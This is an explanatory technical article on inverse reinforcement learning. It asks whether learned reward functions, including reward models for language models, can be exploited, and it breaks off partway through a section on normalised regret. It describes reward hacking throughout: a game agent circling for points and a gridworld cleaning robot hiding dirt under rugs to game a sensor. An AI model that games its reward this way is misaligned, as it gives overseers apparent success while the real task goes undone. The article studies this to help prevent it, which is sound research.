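# Can Reward Functions Learned by Inverse Reinforcement Learning Be Exploited, and How Can That Be Tested?

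## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour, usually that of a competent person or machine. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each thing an agent does, with higher numbers for better actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that earns as much as possible under a given reward function. IRL is also called inverse optimal control in control theory and structural estimation in economics (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*). If an engineer uses the inferred reward to train a new system, it matters a good deal whether a system that scores highly under that reward has actually done the task.

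### A robot that has to clean a room

Researchers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step, where each action affects both the agent's immediate reward and the situation it faces next. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a small example, a room laid out as a five-by-five grid. Four cells hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. A robot moves around the grid in episodes of 40 steps and can carry one unit of dirt at a time.

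The **state** is everything that affects what can happen next: the contents of each cell, the robot's position, and whether it is carrying dirt. The **actions** are the robot's choices. It has six: four moves, a vacuum action that picks dirt up (or drops it, if the robot is on the bin), and an action that lays a rug over the dirt in the current cell. The **transition function** gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reliable robot that drives north always ends up one cell north, but the model also allows moves to fail. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a larger grid in its experiments, where 30 percent of moves fail and send the agent in a random direction. Osei's designer wants the dirt in the bin, so the **reward** is 1 for each delivery and 0 for everything else. This is the true reward, the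 one that expresses what the designer wants.

A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies we need a single number for each, and that number is the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and the expectation averages over the episodes the policy might produce. Rewards after an episode ends are zero. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Osei sets it at 0.95, so a delivery at step 10 adds about 0.60 to the return and a delivery at step 39 adds about 0.14. A robot that delivers all four units quickly therefore earns a higher return than one that delivers the same four slowly. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end.

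Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The algorithm typically does not know the transition function, so it has to learn by trial and error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the oldest methods. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The algorithm runs some episodes, adds up the reward in each, and changes the parameters to make actions from high-scoring episodes more probable and those from low-scoring episodes less probable. It then repeats the process. Osei's robot instead uses a network that estimates the return from each action, and favours the action with the highest estimate. In both methods, only the reward guides the search, so the algorithm has no access to anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward.

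### Why infer a reward instead of writing one

A reward such as "one point per delivery" is easy to write down, but most tasks people care about are harder to specify. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving would need an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could confidently supply the weights, even though they could both drive. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying a reward, and it is how people teach each other. A **demonstration** is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task.

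Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They argued for learning the reward, and not only the behaviour, on the grounds that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a claim that later papers often quote.

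The cleaning robot shows how a reward can describe a task more compactly than a policy and remain useful when conditions change. Each of the four dirty cells can end up dirty, covered or empty, the robot can stand in any of 25 places, and it is either carrying something or not. That makes up to 4,050 states, and a policy has to specify an action in every one of them, while the reward can be stated in one sentence. If the bin moves to the opposite corner, the old policy sends the robot to the wrong place, but the reward for a delivery still applies, and a new search will use it to produce a new policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even slightly more noise in the transitions is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while leaving the reward unchanged.

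Ng and Russell call this advantage of rewards over policies a presupposition of the field. Nobody has proved it as a theorem. The claim is also about the true reward, and an algorithm's estimate of that reward may not have the same properties. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators choose their actions, an inferred reward is not guaranteed to transfer. If the transition function or the discount factor differs even slightly from the one in training, the best policy under the inferred reward may not be the best under the true one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how travellers choose routes, states that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference, rather than the congestion in one city or the quirks of one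 sensor.

### Copying the actions directly

There is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations, which is to skip the reward and copy. **Behavioural cloning** treats the recorded states as inputs and the recorded actions as correct answers, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning:

$$\pi_{BC} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The chosen policy is the available one that gives the highest probability to the actions a that the demonstrator took in the states s of the dataset D. Choosing it requires no reward and no trial runs in the environment.

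If the cloned cleaning robot turns one cell too early, it reaches a cell that the demonstrator never visited. The demonstrations don't show what to do there, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate the standard result. If the policy errs at a rate ε on the states the expert visits, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes over an episode of T steps grows with T²ε. If the learner can instead train on the states it reaches, with an expert naming the right action in each, the bound grows only with Tε. For 40 steps and an error rate of one percent, these terms are 16 and 0.4. They are worst cases, and a cloned policy will often do much better, but the difference is why people use more complicated methods than cloning.

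IRL methods generally let the learner act in the environment during training, so it experiences the consequences of its own errors before deployment. Swamy and colleagues count this as one of three advantages of IRL over copying. Another is transfer to new instances of a problem. The third is that IRL considers only policies that are close to optimal for some reward in a fairly small class, which rules out a lot of incoherent behaviour that would happen to fit the data. But IRL takes more computation, because the usual algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem repeatedly as they adjust the reward.

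### Reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a failure of a hand-written reward. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. They assumed that the score would track the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

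In **reward hacking**, an agent gains return under a proxy reward that stands in for the true one, while losing return under the true reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it informally as a clever, easy solution that maximises the written objective but perverts the designer's intent. One of the paper's imagined cases is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and learns to cover the messes up.

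Osei's room turns that case into an experiment. Instead of the true reward, the robot trains on a simple sensor that counts the cells that do not read as dirty. Vacuuming a cell raises the count, and so does putting a rug on it. The training signal rewards each rise in the count and adds a small hint that guides the robot towards its next target. Discounting then favours rugs because they are faster. A robot that vacuums can carry only one unit of dirt, so it has to visit the bin before it can clean a second cell, while a robot that uses rugs can go straight on. If the vacuuming robot reaches its second cell at step 10 and the other reaches it at step 4, the same rise in the count is worth 0.60 to the first and 0.81 to the second.

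After 500 episodes of training, the robot's final policy reached a sensor reading of 23 out of a maximum of 24 without delivering any dirt. This was one agent on one fixed layout, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Osei's other check gives better evidence about the reward itself. Two hand-coded policies, one that always covers dirt and one that always delivers it, ran on 20 random layouts. Their final sensor readings averaged 24.0 and 23.9, too close to tell the policies apart, although the covering policy made no deliveries and the delivering policy averaged 3.6.

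### Does it help that the reward came from good behaviour?

An inferred reward is also a proxy, because an algorithm uses a limited set of demonstrations to estimate what the demonstrator wanted. The question is whether learning a reward this way prevents a policy from scoring highly without doing what the demonstrator wanted.

Learning from demonstrations may give some protection against reward exploitation. Clark and Amodei suggested it as a remedy for the boat that went in circles, on fire, instead of finishing the race, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course and a system that learns from them would do the same. A method that fits a reward to human play has evidence that people try to finish, which the game's score did not provide.

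But demonstrations mostly record things going well, so they contain little about bad behaviour. Suppose the honest cleaning policy is the demonstrator and an algorithm accepts any reward under which the demonstrator's final result is close to the best possible. The sensor reading, which the trained robot gamed, would qualify because the honest policy scores 23.9 out of 24 on it. Real IRL methods require more than this, though how much more varies a lot. There is also a general reason to worry whenever one algorithm maximises something that another has estimated. Gammelli and colleagues warn that a planner using a learned model of an environment will exploit the model's errors wherever they predict high performance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They concluded that rewards learned by IRL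 are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy and not as specifications to optimise, but added that their definitions are conservative, which weakens the conclusion.

### Imitating the expert, or optimising the reward later

Skalse and colleagues' distinction matters because people use IRL for two rather different jobs, and the risk is not the same in both. (Economists and cognitive scientists often have yet another purpose, which is to read the reward as an account of what someone values.)

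In machine learning the more common job is **imitation**. The user wants a policy that performs like the expert, and the reward is a tool for getting there. Abbeel and Ng show why the tool can be wrong without doing harm. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Write μ(π) for the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average. The return is then w · μ(π). If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, it follows that

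$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E))| \le \varepsilon$$

where π_E is the expert's policy. This holds for every permitted set of weights, so the learner never has to find the right ones. A cleaning robot that matches an honest expert on deliveries and on covered cells earns the expert's return, whatever either is worth.

The weak point is the list of features. If the sensor reading is the only feature, a robot can match the expert's total by covering the dirt with rugs while leaving the bin empty. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss stays in proportion to the part of the true reward that the features miss, but in the cleaning case the features miss nearly all of it.

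The other job is to **obtain a reward and optimise it afterwards**. Someone freezes the inferred reward and uses it in a new search, often because the environment has changed or because they hope to do better than the demonstrator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for this. They recovered rewards and then trained policies on them in environments that differed significantly from the original, with much better results than earlier methods. Developers of language models do something similar on a far larger scale. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons between pairs of answers, freeze it, and train the language model against it. Sun and van der Schaar treat this procedure as a form of IRL.

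An imitation algorithm keeps updating the reward while it trains the policy. If the policy finds behaviour that scores well but looks unlike the expert's, the next update can lower that behaviour's score. At the end, the user keeps the policy and can discard the reward. If the reward is instead frozen and used to search for a new policy, these corrections stop. The reward must then not be exploitable by any policy the new search can reach, including policies that never came up while the reward was being learned.

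## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function

The main IRL methods all look for a reward under which the demonstrator does at least as well as other policies would. They differ in which other policies they consider and how thoroughly they search for them, and these differences largely determine whether there is reason to trust the reward once it is frozen.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

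Ng and Russell started with an easy version of the problem, in which there are few states, the demonstrator's policy is optimal, and the engineer knows the entire policy and the transition function. They asked which rewards the policy could be optimal for.

A policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would raise its return. For a reward R that depends only on the state, this gives a condition for every action a:

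$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

P_E holds the transition probabilities when the agent takes the expert's action in each state, P_a holds them when it takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP_E)⁻¹ gives the expected return from each state under the expert's policy. So each row requires the expert's action to lead to states with at least as high an expected return, on average, as the states action a leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) derives the same condition from Bellman's optimality condition, the standard test of whether a policy is optimal.

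Suppose a robot is either at its charging dock or away from it. One action takes it to the dock or keeps it there, the other takes it away, and the expert always chooses the dock. The condition reduces to R(dock) ≥ R(away). A reward of 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere satisfies it, and so does a reward of 0 at the dock and −1,000 elsewhere.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality, because R = 0 makes the left-hand side zero whatever the transition probabilities are. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including the expert's. The condition rules out some rewards but can't pick one, and the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy a key issue in all cases. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones, which linear programming can find efficiently. If rewards must lie between 0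 and 1, this method gives the robot's dock 1 and everywhere else 0. That answer is sensible, but it relies on a preference for clear separation that Ng and Russell added and described as a heuristic, and that doesn't come from the expert's behaviour.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019) analysed a related method that also favours small rewards. They showed that, with n states and k actions, it needs on the order of n² log(nk) samples. For the cleaning room's 4,050 states and six actions, that is about 166 million, before any constant factor. They guarantee that the reward will generate a policy that passes the optimality test, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is the reward the expert had in mind.

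### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided the question of which reward is right. As explained earlier, a learner whose feature totals μ(π) come within ε of the expert's totals μ_E loses at most ε in return, whatever the true weights w are, provided that their absolute values sum to at most 1. The proof takes one line:

$$|w \cdot \mu_E - w \cdot \mu(\pi)| \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_2 \;\le\; 1 \cdot \varepsilon$$

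The left-hand inequality holds by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The right-hand inequality holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward function has two features, deliveries and rug-covered cells, with true weights of 0.8 and −0.2. The figures below are invented, but they are roughly what a discount factor of 0.95 and four units of dirt would produce.

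| Policy | Deliveries (discounted) | Cells covered (discounted) | Return under the true weights (0.8, −0.2) | Return under other weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.60 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Learner that nearly matches | 1.51 | 0.12 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Robot that only covers dirt | 0 | 2.70 | −0.54 | 1.35 |

The learner's features differ from the expert's by 0.09 and 0.12, a distance of 0.15. Its true return is about 0.10 lower than the expert's, within the bound. If the true weights were 0 and −1, so that only rugs mattered, its return would be 0.12 lower, also within the bound.

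But the bound covers only the learner's policy, not the reward. The reward in the last column gives equal credit for deliveries and rugs. The expert and the learner score almost the same under it, as the bound requires for any permitted weights. A robot that only covers dirt scores far higher than either, but its true return is negative. Using the learner's policy would therefore be fine, but optimising this reward would produce a robot that fills the room with rugs.

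The method that Abbeel and Ng use to find a matching policy would in fact reject this reward, because it searches for the best policy under every reward it proposes:

1. Pick any policy and measure its features.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

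If step 2 produced equal weights on deliveries and rugs, step 4 would find the covering policy, and the next set of weights would have to give the expert a higher score than that policy too.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns a collection of policies. At least one of them does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, but the algorithm can't identify which one because it has no access to that reward. They suggest either having a person test the policies and pick one, or having the agent choose among them at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that make the average features match the expert's. No single reward function used by the algorithm has to produce that mixture. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

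"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives a worst-case formula for the number of demonstrations its method needs. With two features, a discount factor of 0.95, an error tolerance ε of 0.15 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives roughly 310,000. In the paper's experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more.

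Abbeel and Ng also tested the algorithm on a simulated highway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm imitated every style, and the weights it used mostly look reasonable. Collisions carry a penalty in the careful style and a large bonus in the "nasty" style, where the goal was to hit as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weight on collisions there was slightly positive, at 0.009, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them. A weight this small may not have affected the driving at all, but it still describes what the driver wanted slightly wrongly, and the theory does not guarantee that such errors will always be small.

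### Maximum entropy and imperfect demonstrators

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and then there may be no interesting reward under which they are optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming that people choose better paths more often, but not always. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to any particular path beyond what the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ the probability

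$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. An assumption of this kind, about how the demonstrator's actions follow from its reward, is a **behavioural model**.

Learning then means choosing the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations has a simple gradient:

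$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a linear reward, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average features minus the model's expected features under its current weights. If the expert's average for a feature is higher than the model's expected value, gradient ascent raises the weight on that feature.

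In a simple example, a cleaning robot can end an episode by delivering a unit of dirt, covering it, or doing nothing. In 20 demonstrations, the expert delivers 16 times, covers once and does nothing three times, so its average features are 0.80 deliveries and 0.05 covers. With both weights at zero, the model gives each outcome a probability of one third. The gradient is 0.47 for deliveries and −0.28 for covers. After one step of size 1, the model delivers 48 percent of the time and covers 22 percent. Further steps converge to weights of 1.67 and −1.10, where the model matches the expert by delivering 80 percent of the time, covering 5 percent and doing nothing 15 percent.

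Covering dirt ends up with a negative weight, even though the expert almost never did it, because the model's early predictions included far too much of it. The learning process thus supplies bad behaviour for comparison, which partly answers the worry that demonstrations contain little information about it. It can do this only for paths it considers and features on its list.

Listing every path is impractical in a large problem because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end, computing the total weight of all the paths that could follow each state, and then forwards to find how often the model visits each state. They applied this to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. The reward used 22 features, such as road type and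 the number of left turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72 percent for a model that picked the fastest route. This is good evidence that the reward predicts what similar drivers do on similar roads, but the researchers did not test optimising it anywhere else.

Maximum entropy IRL needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the entropy of whole paths also counts randomness in the environment, so it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL, now the most popular version, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It models the demonstrator as maximising its return plus a bonus for varying its actions.

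Gleave and Toyer's derivation also clarifies what the recovered weights are. They start with no reward and look for the most random policy that matches the expert's features. They attach a penalty to each mismatch, and the sizes of these penalties are the reward weights. The recovered reward is therefore whatever set of weights makes a policy behave like the expert in this environment. It may coincide with what the expert values, but the derivation requires only that the features match.

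### Inverse reinforcement learning as a game

These methods have a common form, which Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, describe as a game between two players. One picks a reward function f from a permitted class, and the other picks a policy:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{f}\ J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

Here J(π, f) is the return of policy π under reward f. The reward player chooses f to make the expert's return high and the learner's low, so it gives higher reward to whatever the expert does more than the learner. The policy player then changes π to shrink the gap. If the reward is a sum of features with weights θ, the gap is θ · (μ_E − μ(π)), and it grows fastest when θ moves in the direction μ_E − μ(π). This is the gradient from maximum-entropy IRL, expert features minus learner features, so that gradient is also the reward player's best small step.

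Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, plays this game with neural networks and does not need a list of features. The reward player is a **discriminator**, a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs the probability D(s, a) that the pair came from the expert. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note the connection to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the objective is

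$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

Training the discriminator raises this number by making it better at telling the two sources apart, while training the policy lowers it by producing behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In effect, the policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D) at each step, which is high wherever the discriminator assigns a high probability that the behaviour is the expert's.

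### Solving the policy fully, or taking small steps

The two ways to play the game lead to rewards of very different quality. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy IRL find the best policy for each proposed reward, then adjust the reward and repeat. GAIL and most other modern methods alternate between small adjustments to the reward and small improvements to the policy.

Fully solving for the best policy at each step gives a reason to expect the final reward to work. When maximum-entropy IRL stops, it has just found the best policy under the final weights (counting the bonus for varied actions), and that policy matches the expert's features. Training a new policy on those weights in the same environment repeats a calculation already known to give a good result. Sapora and colleagues point to successful retraining with such methods in robotics, computer vision and human–computer interaction.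 The argument is weaker for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, where the matching policy may be a mixture that no single reward produces. It also doesn't apply to a new environment, or when the search was so difficult that it only roughly approximated the best policy.

This reason no longer holds when the policy changes in small steps. Under the earlier reward, which gives 0.5 for a delivery and 0.5 for a rug, a full search immediately finds the covering robot. But a learner that already behaves much like the expert, and changes only a little at each step, may go on delivering dirt for a long time. It rarely covers anything, so the reward's mistake about rugs barely shows up in the comparison with the expert. If training stops at that point, the policy is good but the reward still contains the mistake. A new policy trained from scratch on that reward doesn't start out delivering dirt, and can easily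 learn to use rugs.

Sapora and colleagues found in experiments that agents trained from scratch on rewards from standard small-step methods consistently failed to perform well, even in the original environment.

Algorithms take small steps because fully solving a large problem with neural networks may require an impractical number of trial runs. Full solving would be wasteful if the user only wants a policy.

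### What the discriminator learns in the end

GAIL's reward has a further problem, which comes from success. For any fixed policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend on that state and action. If the learner becomes indistinguishable from the expert, the two shares are equal and D is one half everywhere they go. GAIL's reward is then −log(0.5), or about 0.69, for every step. Another common choice, log D − log(1 − D), gives exactly zero. This is the all-zero reward that satisfied Ng and Russell's condition, or a constant that is no more informative.

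A constant reward of 0.69 isn't always harmless either. If episodes can end early, it rewards the agent for prolonging them, whether or not that helps with the task. In states that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the discriminator has no training data, so its output depends on how the network extrapolates. A new policy starts by acting more or less at random, so it will spend much of its early training in those states.

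In practice the learner rarely becomes a perfect copy of the expert, so the discriminator usually retains some information, but that information is about the gap between the expert and the current learner. Suppose the expert spends 30 percent of its time vacuuming and the learner spends 40 percent. The discriminator outputs 0.43 for vacuuming, so the reward log D − log(1 − D) is −0.29. This reward is useful for the current learner, which should vacuum less, but if it were used to train a new robot that has never vacuumed, it would penalize the main thing the robot needs to learn. Adversarial IRL, the method of Fu, Luo and Levine, builds its discriminator around a separate reward network to avoid this dependence on the learner.

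### The same ideas in language models

A language model's output fits the same framework. Sun and van der Schaar treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and appending that token to the text as the transition. The reward is missing because there is no rule for scoring most answers.

If developers have demonstrations, meaning good answers written by people, the simplest approach is to train the model to predict them. This is behavioural cloning, which the field calls supervised fine-tuning, and it penalises the model for giving low probability to the demonstrated answers. The alternative is to penalise the model for producing answers the demonstrator would be unlikely to give, but that requires knowing the demonstrator's probabilities. Sun and van der Schaar describe how a discriminator can avoid this requirement. It learns to tell human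 answers from the model's, and log D − log(1 − D) becomes the reward for a complete answer. As with a robot, this reward goes to zero as the model's answers become indistinguishable from the human ones.

The more common approach, mentioned earlier, fits a reward model r to annotators' comparisons between two answers to the same query x. It predicts their choices with this formula:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

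This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which has the same form as Ziebart and colleagues' formula when only two paths are possible. If one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the model predicts that annotators will prefer it 73 percent of the time. A 2-point difference raises that to 88 percent.

But maximum-entropy IRL searches for the best behaviour under the current reward before each update, whereas the standard procedure for language models fits the reward to a fixed set of comparisons without this search and then freezes it. Developers first search seriously for high-scoring answers, and so risk exploiting errors in the reward, when they later train the language model against it or generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. They can restore some of the correction that the earlier search would have provided by collecting fresh comparisons on the trained model's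 answers and fitting the reward again. During training they also usually add a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less probable under a reference model, which keeps the search fairly close to the kind of text the reward model learned from.

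## What makes a reward function exploitable

A reward recovered from limited data will contain errors, but many of them don't matter. If the cleaning robot's reward is slightly too low for the second delivery, its best policy may not change, while a small bonus for rugs could change it completely. For someone who freezes a reward and optimises it, the reward is exploitable if the search can find a policy that scores highly under it but badly under the true reward. This can be defined precisely in several ways, which can give different answers for the same reward.

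### Hackable pairs

The strictest definition comes from Skalse and colleagues, whose 2022 paper compares two reward functions on a given set of policies in a given environment. Write J₁(π) for the return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) for its return under the second. The two rewards are **hackable** on the set if it contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

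A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Suppose the cleaning robot has three policies. A delivers the dirt quickly, B delivers it slowly, and C covers it with rugs. Their true returns are 10, 6 and 0, while a recovered reward, the proxy, gives them 8, 7 and 12. On A and B alone, the true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair, because moving from B to A raises both returns. Adding C makes the pair hackable, because moving from A to C raises the proxy return from 8 to 12 and lowers the true return from 10 to 0. The proxy is the same in both cases, but someone who checked it only on A and B would not have found the problem.

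Ties don't count as reversals. If the proxy gave C a return of 7, the same as B, the pair would be unhackable on all three policies. Useful unhackable proxies usually treat some policies as equal when the true reward separates them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If each policy is just a choice of which rooms to clean, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

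### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Proxies that rely on ties stop being safe once the robot can mix its policies. For example, under the proxy that scores A, B and C at 8, 7 and 7, the robot could choose a policy at the start of each episode, following A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.9. Its average return would be 7.1 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. This mixture beats B by 0.1 under the proxy but loses to it by 5 under the true reward.

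Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all the policies whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they must rank all the policies in the set identically.

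The reason is that return is linear in **visit counts**. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is each reward multiplied by its visit count and added up:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and policies with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards pass through the same policy at different tilts, they cross, leaving a wedge where return is higher under one reward and lower under the other. An open set contains policies in every direction from that point, so some policy lies in the wedge and the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have matching surfaces. Because return is linear in visit counts, surfaces that match at one point are parallel everywhere, so the two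 rewards rank all policies the same way.

A proxy can be hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward about very few policy changes. In an earlier example, the true reward gave weights of 0.8 to deliveries and −0.2 to covered cells. Suppose a proxy gives covered cells a weight of −0.19 instead. A policy change that adds 0.1 deliveries and 0.41 covered cells then lowers the true return by 0.002 and raises the proxy return by about the same amount. This makes the pair hackable, but the loss is too small to matter.

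The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, because the policies within some small margin of the best contain an open set. So do the policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state. But Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward, a finite set of policies allows some proxy that is unhackable and non-trivial but ranks the policies differently. They find this proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite and stopping at the first tie between policies.

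*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because with only two policies, such as A and B, any proxy ranks them correctly, reverses them or ties them, and a tie makes the proxy trivial. Even with the correction, the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that an IRL algorithm has found one.

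Based on this theorem, Skalse and colleagues argue that rewards from IRL are better treated as aids to learning a policy than as targets. They add that users should validate the resulting policy before deploying it. But they call their definition "strict, arguably too strict", because it counts policies that score badly under the proxy and well under the true reward, which a search on the proxy is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also doesn't account for how much true return is lost in a reversal or how likely a search is to reach it.

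These caveats weaken the conclusion a good deal. The theorem applies equally to hand-written rewards, so it gives no special reason to distrust IRL, and it puts the proxy with a weight of −0.19 in the same category as one that rewards rugs. Experiments also suggest that many hackable rewards cause less trouble than the word "hackable" implies. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised proxies in about 30,400 cases across small simulated environments. Almost all of these pairs of proxy and true reward should be hackable by the theorem, but the true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased in only 19.3 percent of cases. The other cases weren't necessarily harmless, because a true return that never falls can still end up well short of the best available.

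### Measuring how bad the result would be

Weaker measures are more informative. The table applies four of them to the three policies and includes a second proxy under which C scores 7.5 instead of 12.

| Measure | A and B only | All three, C scores 12 | All three, C scores 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable on these policies? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised regret of the proxy's best policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
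| Is the proxy's best policy worse than B? | No | Yes | No |
| STARC distance (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

**Normalised regret** is the true return lost by following the proxy's best policy, as a share of the largest possible loss:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi})}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}$$

Here J is the true return and π̂ is the best policy under the proxy. If C scores 12, the robot chooses C and loses all 10 units it could lose, so the normalised regret is 1. If C scores 7.5, the proxy still wrongly ranks C above B, but the robot chooses A and loses nothing.

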